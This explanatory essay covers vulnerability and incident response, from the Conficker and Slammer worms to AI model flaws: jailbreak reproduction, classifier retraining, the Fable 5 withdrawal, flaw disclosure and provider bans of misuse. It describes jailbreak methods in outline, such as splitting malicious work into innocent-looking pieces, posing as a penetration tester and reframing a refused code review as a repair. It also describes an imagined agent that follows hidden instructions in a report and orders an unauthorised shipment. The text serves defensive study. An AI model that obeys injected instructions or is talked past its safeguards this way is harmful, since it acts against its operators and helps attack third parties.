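The test compared so few campaigns that it could have missed a modest benefit. Germany also did much of its work on Conficker before its campaign began, and some providers may have ignored a botnet that nobody controlled any more. If they did, they were probably wrong, because between 6% and 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker, depending on the counting method.

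Cleanup was difficult partly because Conficker turned off Windows updates and blocked antivirus programs, so automatic fixes couldn't reach infected machines and their owners had to act. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which suggests that its remaining victims rarely replaced their computers.

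### The arithmetic of a fast worm

The Conficker Working Group had weeks to organise, but defenders had only a few minutes to respond to the Slammer worm, which began to spread on 25 January 2003. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. Computers send data over the internet in packets, and the whole worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

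Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had set out the mathematics of such worms the year before. Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, and let $K$ be the number of new victims each copy finds per unit of time at the start. As the infection spreads, more of the computers that a copy finds already have the worm, and only a fraction $1-a$ of them are new victims. The infected share therefore grows as

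$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}},$$

where $T$ is the moment when the worm has reached half of the vulnerable computers. This is the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. Early on, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of $\ln 2 / K$. Later it slows because the worm runs out of victims. The model assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak and that all copies spread equally fast.

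Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds in the first minute. They counted 74,856 infected addresses, which is a lower bound. If one computer starts the outbreak and nothing slows it, 16 doublings produce $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ infected computers in

$$16 \times 8.5 = 136 \text{ seconds},$$

or little more than two minutes. After one minute there would be only about 130 infected computers, few enough to escape notice, and after two minutes nearly 18,000. The full equation, which allows for the shortage of victims towards the end, gives about 2 minutes 45 seconds to reach 90% of 75,000.

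The worm may have spread even faster. Moore and colleagues treat a doubling time of 8.5 seconds as equivalent to 7 new victims a minute for each copy, but at that rate 8.5 seconds is the average time a copy needs to find one victim. In the logistic equation, $K = 7$ per minute gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds.

Slammer soon fell behind this schedule because its own traffic overloaded the networks it spread through. After about three minutes, its copies were sending more than 55 million packets a second and competing for the same connections, and some networks had collapsed. Even so, Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but the traffic alone caused flight cancellations and disabled cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the journal version of the analysis, adds that emergency call terminals failed in Bellevue,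 Washington.

Network administrators reacted quickly. Within an hour, many were blocking the worm's packets, which was easy because Slammer used a channel that carried little other important traffic. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the infection, because even the earliest were installed long after the worm had reached almost every computer it could infect.

To limit the Slammer worm to about 750 computers, 1% of the number it infected, a team would have had to notice it, decide what to do and contain it within 81 seconds of the first infection. No group of people can do that across the internet. The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled every 37 minutes and infected about 359,000 computers. By the same calculation, defenders would have had about seven hours to limit it to 1% of that number. A practised team might manage that if somebody spotted the worm early.

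People can achieve much more between outbreaks than during them. Code Red stopped spreading on 19 July 2001, as it was programmed to, and started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each copy of the worm found 1.8 victims an hour at the start of the first outbreak but only 0.7 at the start of the second. Code Red picked addresses at random, so the rate at which it found victims was proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. The drop therefore suggests that owners had fixed more than half of those machines between the outbreaks. Before Slammer, people had six months to install the patch, and an hour after the outbreak began they could still clear the congestion it caused. In the first minutes, however, only automatic defences that were already running could have kept the number of infections down.

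### How much credit response teams deserve

By 2008 worms like Slammer had become rare. The Rendon Group quotes Microsoft as saying that the flaw behind Conficker was apparently the first in Windows in several years that a worm could properly exploit. Response teams probably don't deserve most of the credit. Microsoft had turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, and was also checking its code more carefully and encouraging automatic updates. Criminals had changed their methods too, since a quiet botnet makes more money than a worm that crashes the network it runs on.

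Conficker provides some evidence on automatic updates. Users of pirated software often turn them off for fear that an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues found that peak infections were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy rates as in countries with low ones, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows and for each country's general level of digital development. They concluded that automatic updates and clean-ups are among the strongest tools available. That is probably right, although countries with a lot of piracy differ in other ways that the comparison may not capture.

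The contributions are also hard to separate because each depends on the others. An automatic update can only deliver a patch that exists, and the patch may exist because a researcher reported the flaw to CERT/CC and the maker wanted to meet the deadline. Asghari and colleagues suggested testing whether the number of response teams in a country affected its infections, but left this to future work. The evidence so far suggests that response teams sped up patches, but the larger fall in infections probably owes more to measures that protect users without requiring them to act.

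### The system in 2026

As of 2026, the CVE programme's funding appears secure, but NIST has struggled to keep its National Vulnerability Database up to date since February 2024, when it cut back the work of adding severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. NIST announced in March 2025 that it had returned to its earlier pace, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to software that is critical or that the federal government relies on. Security teams elsewhere have to analyse more of the other entries themselves.

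AI is adding to the workload. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published that June by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The twelvefold rise in Microsoft's monthly fixes between March and September suggests that this gain has since become substantial, at least for a company with the staff to use it.

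A heavier load of fixes is partly good news, because once a maker fixes a flaw, attackers can't use it against updated machines. But someone still has to install each fix. Heartbleed was a single, well-known flaw, and thousands of sites had not patched it after two months. Nobody has yet measured how well the kind of organisation that runs such sites copes with hundreds of fixes a month.

### A disclosure without the details

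On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the usual procedure suits them poorly. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

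Reporting privately first is normal in coordinated disclosure. Here, no single maker can write a patch, because the flaw is in mathematics that many products use. NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, are already available as a replacement. They use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, but each organisation still has to move its own systems to them. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected this to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

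Advisories normally explain what is wrong eventually, but this one calls for an expensive migration by users who don't know which of their systems are most exposed. Independent cryptographers also can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat". Both descriptions could be accurate, for example if an attack is possible but still very expensive, but outsiders can't tell. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported.

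Secrecy is still defensible here, because publishing the methods would help attackers immediately, while the migration will take months or years. Secrecy works only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. The statement does not specify whether the two companies found the same ones, but two separate discoveries in recent months suggest that others could follow. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to have continued, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

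If organisations behave as they did after Heartbleed, the largest will migrate quickly and many smaller ones will take far longer. If the weaknesses let attackers decrypt messages they have already copied, neither migration nor any other response can make those messages secret again.

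## Can a flaw in an AI model be reported and fixed like a flaw in software?

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually identify the lines of code that cause it, change them and test the result. An AI model, by contrast, is a file of billions of parameters, which training adjusted little by little until the model's answers were good enough. Its ability to answer chemistry questions and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests are spread across the same parameters, so nobody can remove a flaw by deleting one part of the file.

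A typical flaw in a model is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak might work three times in ten. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls these flaws "transferable".

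### Reproducing a flaw that comes and goes

Software response depends on someone being able to reproduce the flaw, and models make this harder. One successful demonstration doesn't show how often a jailbreak works, so Longpre and Appel want reports to include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Testing a fix takes statistics too. If an attack still succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, it will fail $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%, a tester needs

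$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge 299,$$

or about 300 failures without a single success. Even then, the tester has learned only about that exact attack.

She also has to test the right system. Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers need these details to fix a flaw, but that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

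Agents are even harder to investigate, because they consult outside services and update their memory as they work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce after an incident. Good records would help, but Microsoft has pointed out that privacy defaults such as minimal logging leave investigators with less evidence.

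An AI company may also disagree that a reported behaviour is a flaw. SecurityWeek described a dispute in June 2026 over a researcher's claim to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Software companies dispute reports too, but a bug like Heartbleed, which let strangers read a server's memory, is plainly a flaw, whereas whether a model's output reveals too much is often a matter of judgement.

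### From blocking an account to withdrawing the model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of what a provider can do about a dangerous model already in use. It adapts the response cycle of computer security and describes fixes ranging from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. The table compares six fixes. Most of the delays it lists are rough estimates, because providers seldom publish how long a fix takes.

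| Fix | Likely delay | Side effects | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes, once the provider identifies the user | May cut off innocent people | Other users can exploit the same flaw, and the attacker can open a new account |
| Change a filter or system prompt | Hours | Blocks some harmless requests | Reworded attacks |
| Retrain a classifier | Hours to weeks | More false alarms, at least at first | The model's underlying ability, and unfamiliar attacks |
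| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | May change unrelated behaviour | Abilities that the new training only discourages |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to hours, if the old version is ready | Loses improvements and can break dependent services | Flaws that both versions share |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everyone loses the service | The same flaw in other companies' models |

Blocking an account works only if the provider knows who is behind it. O'Brien and colleagues noted that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who use a model through another company's app are not. A provider can also limit how many requests each customer makes. In one of their imagined cases, a company limits requests to slow a political destabilisation campaign run by AI agents, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that depend on the model.

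A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Changing it takes little work, but the model may not follow the new instructions when someone is trying to get around them. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones that look harmful. A provider can retrain it without changing how the main model behaves, because the two are separate.

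Retraining the model often doesn't fully fix the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that training on human feedback, a standard method, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Another jailbreak may get the model to give them again.

Providers can roll back or withdraw a model quickly, but they hesitate because other people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so few businesses had time to build anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model that many products relied on, particularly if customers might move to a competitor that took fewer precautions.

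### What a classifier can learn from one attack

Retraining a classifier is the fix most like an antivirus update. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how well it could work in *Rapid Response* (2024). Nobody had built a model that resisted every jailbreak, and attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. The paper proposed that providers should instead get good at blocking attacks they had just seen.

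The researchers used six known kinds of jailbreak, including some that disguised a harmful request and others that built up to it over a conversation. They targeted GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming requests. For each kind of attack, they gave a defence a few successful examples, then tried new attacks of the same kind and variants that the examples didn't cover.

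All five defences tested used another language model to write imitations of the observed attacks, about 1,000 for each kind, to provide more examples to learn from. The best one retrained the classifier on these imitations along with harmless requests. After seeing one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of the variants by more than 15. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

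Another defence generated text patterns that matched the attacks, like antivirus signatures. It also learned quickly from a single example but, like a signature, lost much more of its effectiveness against the variants.

A fifteenfold reduction is less protection than it sounds if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time before the fix. Afterwards, its variants work about 3.2% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success when

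$$1-(1-0.032)^n = 0.5, \qquad n \approx 21.$$

For the original kind of attack, the same calculation gives more than 300 attempts. A provider can more easily notice and block somebody who sends dozens of suspicious requests than somebody who succeeds at once, so the classifier and the account block are more effective together than separately.

The experiment favoured the defenders in two ways. The researchers assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which it can't do if it never looks at the conversation. They also chose the variants in advance, so nobody was studying the updated classifier and trying to get around it. They measured how few examples a defence needs, but not how long a provider takes to find them, which could be the slower part in practice.

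### Fable 5 and how long a fix lasts

Anthropic had to make such a fix under pressure in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to block help with dangerous hacking. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

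Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended targeted restrictions to avoid this kind of disruption, but these only work if the provider can identify which users to restrict.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Testers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

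The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Variants will probably succeed more often, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

It's also unclear how much there was to fix. Every model Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who denied that Amazon's team had bypassed a safeguard. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems, so the team asked it to repair the code and then turned its output into tests of the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, the new classifier has made a useful skill harder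 for both defenders and attackers to use rather than repairing a defect, a trade-off that software patches rarely involve.

There is little evidence yet on how long fixes last, and the best figures compare successive models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, June 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report AI flaws. Its testers counted 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. Fable 5's withdrawal cut its testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Still, the fall is large enough to suggest that much of the protection carries over from one model to the next, or that each new model gets stronger protection of its own.

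Other providers may not have made the same progress. The AI Frontiers article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, in two of four leading models. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. A known attack can therefore keep working on one company's models after it has stopped working on another's.

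### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

If providers can't block every jailbreak, they need to know which ones to deal with first. After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the scale as modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws.

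The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone can find it. The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer can raise the level, such as when no fix will be available for a long time, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, its level is 0 whatever its other scores.

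This makes the rating depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. By contrast, a software flaw's basic score doesn't change just because attackers gain other ways to do the same damage.

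On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably score zero or close to it. Anthropic helped to write the scale and has an interest in how its own failures score, so outsiders should probably score disputed cases. But the scale fills a gap, because in June the company and the government had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak called for action.

### Models that nobody can recall

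Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and restore it with a new classifier because it controlled access to the model. Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so none of them can stay unpatched for months, the way many sites did after Heartbleed. In this respect, the response to flaws in AI can work better than the response to flaws in software.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and download sites can remove the old one, but people who already have a copy can keep using it. They can also turn off any filters, because these run on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their framework because the restrictions they proposed would be "largely unenforceable" for such models.

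Old versions of ordinary software stay in use too, but their owners usually want the patch, because a flaw in something like a router endangers the person who owns it. A flaw that lets an open-weight model help with an attack endangers somebody else, and the person running the model may have chosen it for that reason, so a voluntary update does very little to prevent deliberate misuse. A warning released with a better version should do some good against prompt injection, because the victim is the user, who has the same reason to update as the owner of a router.

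An open-weight model can also undermine the response to flaws in hosted ones. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters hold up well until another company's powerful model leaks. Attackers use the leaked model to devise jailbreaks faster than the first company can block them, and it has to withdraw its own model. Withdrawing a hosted model, however, does little to stop a kind of harm if attackers can get the same help from a model they have downloaded. In the Fable 5 case, one of the models that could write the same exploit demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had released the weights of earlier Kimi models.

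### Telling the companies that need to know

People outside the company often find a flaw first, and the process that follows is less orderly than in software. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security bugs. In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors from 24 organisations set out a fuller plan.

The plan includes legal protection for researchers. A provider's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and testing a model thoroughly may require both. Longpre and Appel propose that providers publish rules for testing and promise not to sue anyone without evidence that the person broke those rules. Software companies that follow official advice already make a similar promise. Many of the AI companies that pay for reports of security bugs exclude safety problems, and the plan would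 have them pay for those reports too.

The plan also calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports in a standard format, pass them to every affected company, and decide when to tell the public. Timing is harder than it is for software. CERT/CC can publish a flaw after 45 days partly because users of the product can then protect themselves. If a jailbreak works on ten models and nine providers have blocked it, publication shows attackers how to jailbreak the tenth. If one of the ten is an open-weight model, waiting longer won't make publication safe. Some jailbreaks may therefore have to stay secret indefinitely, and the centre couldn't hurry a slow provider by threatening to publish them.

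FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a first attempt to build part of this system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, and compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues also judged flaw reporting for AI to be "decades behind" flaw reporting for software, and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

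A reporter using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the report stops there and FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, the form requires only six answers. FLARE-AI then produces a report that computers can sort and suggests which developers, databases and response teams should receive it. The reporter decides where to send it, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports that attackers could steal.

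Sending one report to many organisations could save a lot of work. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, which can mean a day or more of filling in forms. But when FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A shared form can't make competitors trust one another, but it reduces their need to, because the reporter can notify all of them without waiting for the first to pass the report on.

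### Carnegie Mellon's AI response team

FLARE-AI reports can go to CERT/CC and to a newer group at the same university, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team began partial operations in August 2023, a month after Krishnan and Hebert proposed an AI response team in their column, and was fully running by October. Its remit is narrower than the one they proposed, concentrating on vulnerabilities in AI systems that defence and national security organisations use.

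Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that by May 2024 the team's leaders had concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that these occur throughout a system, and that existing security processes can evolve to deal with them. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to sort and diagnose, and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities weren't good enough yet.

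Many flaws in AI systems can be reported and fixed like flaws in other software. For instance, some software for loading models will run malicious code that an attacker has hidden in a model file, and its maker can reproduce and patch that flaw like any other. The comparison is less convincing for jailbreaks and harmful advice, where the software works as designed. A response team that mainly serves the defence sector may see fewer of those cases.

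AISIRT and CERT/CC can check whether a flaw found in one company's AI model also affects other companies' models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT's work and advised on FLARE-AI, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who reports a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors share it. Her team can also issue CVE numbers and advisories so that everyone affected hears about the flaw.

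### Should a jailbreak have a CVE number?

Not everyone agrees that a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, raised the question as early as 2021. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the best-developed case against. It argues that a CVE should identify a specific weakness that somebody can fix, whereas almost any model can be jailbroken if people can query it freely. Numbering each case would only repeat that models have this weakness. In its view, the CVE should usually go to the application around the model, because the fix is to have that application control access and watch for suspicious requests.

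NVIDIA allows one possible exception. If an attacker has poisoned the training data to plant a hidden behaviour, the resulting file is distinct, so people can recognise it and stop using it. A CVE number could help them do that.

OpenAI (2025) takes a similar position in its policy on CVE numbers, which excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report them through separate channels. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. This makes sense if the numbers are meant to tell users what to patch, because users of a hosted model have nothing to patch.

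But a number also gives everyone the same name for a problem. Without one, AI companies that never compare reports could repeat the confusion over the WANK worm when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. NVIDIA is probably right that numbering every jailbreak of every model would add mostly noise. A shared list of jailbreak techniques that records which models each one affects would be more useful, and it could be separate from the CVE list. Some entries would have to stay confidential for as long as the techniques worked.

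### When patching is not enough

Most organisations that use AI did not build the model and can't retrain it. Two guides cover what they can do while a flaw remains. CoSAI recommends disabling the tools a model can use, restricting risky features, tightening filters, slowing down or blocking suspicious requests, and having a person approve the model's actions. If necessary, the operator should switch to an earlier copy of the model it knows is safe. Afterwards, whoever controls the model should retrain it from a trusted version, using clean data, and test its safety and performance again before returning it to full service.

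CoSAI also wants each organisation to decide beforehand who can order these steps. In its example, an incident commander has the final say over taking a model offline, engineers carry out the order, and lawyers advise. This arrangement is common in computer security, but it matters here because people outside the security team bear the consequences.

Containing an AI incident can do more harm than the original problem. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, describes customers of Amazon's cloud business who improvised during an incident. Stopping an agent mid-task can corrupt the records it was working on, and rolling back a model can break services that depend on the newer version. Saul recommends working out in advance what each AI system does for the business, what damage each way of containing it could do, and who may accept that damage. He also warns that the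 evidence will not exist unless someone was recording an agent's prompts and decisions before the incident.

The Japanese guide concentrates on keeping the damage from containment small. It advises an operator to isolate the smallest part that will stop the problem, for example by switching to another model, cutting one outside connection or removing one contaminated file. This requires seeing how the parts depend on one another. Operators who can't see inside a system will tend to shut down too much of it, but seeing a fault doesn't help if they have no means of intervening. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants operators to build in both abilities from the start, including a separate control channel that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves.

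In one of the guide's imagined cases, a planning agent follows instructions hidden in a report and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. The goods leave before anyone notices. The developer says the model is working normally, the company that supplied the agent says the command was unexpected, and the customer can't tell which part failed. In a version with better records and controls, a second AI system detects the hidden instructions and blocks the shipment while other work continues.

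The guide presents this as a vision and reports no trial of it. The second system would also be a model, with flaws that are just as hard to reproduce and patch. An operator who lets it act without approval needs a way to overrule it and some practice in running the warehouse without either system.

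## Can rapid response stop people from misusing AI?

When a criminal uses an AI model to write scam messages, the model may have no flaw to fix. The provider has to find the person and cut off their access, which is more like how a bank fights fraud than like patching software.

The largest providers have standing teams that respond to misuse. Classifiers flag suspicious requests, and investigators read the account's history and look for other accounts controlled by the same people. Providers ban the accounts, retrain their classifiers on what they found, and may warn the victims, the authorities and other companies. They describe some cases in public threat reports, often with lists of web addresses that other defenders can block. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Some investigations start with a warning from another company. OpenAI's *Operation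 “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned Chinese accounts after a lead from Meta, which runs social networks where such campaigns post.

Investigators are needed because individual requests often look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into small pieces. In another case, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 users. These fake users talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the people were paying customers who thought they were talking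 to a human.

Providers wrote these reports themselves and chose which cases to publish. The reports are fairly good evidence of what happens after a provider catches someone, but they can't show how many people it never catches.

### An espionage campaign run by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data.

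The attackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the operation into small jobs that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days the company traced and banned their accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

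Ten days is quick for an investigation of this size, but the attacks were much quicker. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and start exploring the network behind it, while a person spent no more than ten minutes reviewing the work. Copying and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours. Anthropic does not give the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate the full delay.

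The bans cut the attackers off from Claude, which was doing most of the work in the attacks, and probably spared some targets that the group had not yet breached. But they could not recover stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had already given other teams access to some networks, which those teams could keep using without Claude. Only the victims could remove those intruders. The attackers also kept their own software, which was built mostly around freely available security tools and could presumably be connected to another model.

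Claude's errors happened to help the defenders. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or described public information as a major discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Defenders shouldn't count on such errors continuing. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had used Claude to get from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

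### A think tank with unwitting staff

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

The Russian operators ran a think tank called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their own superiors. An academic who studies such campaigns told KJZZ that this shortcut helped get them caught.

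By then, some of their fakes had spread. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a recording in which a water company employee supposedly revealed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that the Bolivian government had to deny it. In Peru, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. At least one event took place. A Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

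OpenAI rated Dark Clark at level 5 on a six-level scale of impact, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. But OpenAI could not confirm everything in the operators' reports, and the operators had reason to exaggerate. They had even asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign lasted about 15 months before OpenAI announced the ban. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

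Banning the accounts did not close the think tank or remove the articles. The public report probably did more to contain the damage, because it gave editors a list of names to check and showed the think tank's employees who was paying them. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) noted that the X and Instagram accounts of one invented journalist appeared to be suspended. The Bolivian government could correct the story about the water supply without OpenAI's help once it knew the story was false.

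### What happens after a ban

People who are banned for misusing AI often come back. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that it called Stop News. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had again banned accounts from the operation, and that the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days.

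A little arithmetic shows why quick returns are such a problem. Suppose a provider takes $D$ days to find an operator's accounts, and the operator takes $R$ days to open new ones. Over many rounds, the operator has access for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{D}{D+R}.$$

If $D$ is 30 days and $R$ is 3, the operator has access 91% of the time. Catching the accounts twice as fast only reduces this to 83%, while making the operator wait 30 days to return would instead reduce it to 50%. These numbers are invented, and a provider that has seen an operator once may find them faster the next time. But checking who opens an account may do more than investigating faster, though it would make the service somewhat less private and convenient for everyone else.

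Identity checks don't help much when an attacker uses somebody else's account. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, switching between keys so that the requests blended in with their owners' requests. Banning such an account punishes the customer whose key was stolen.

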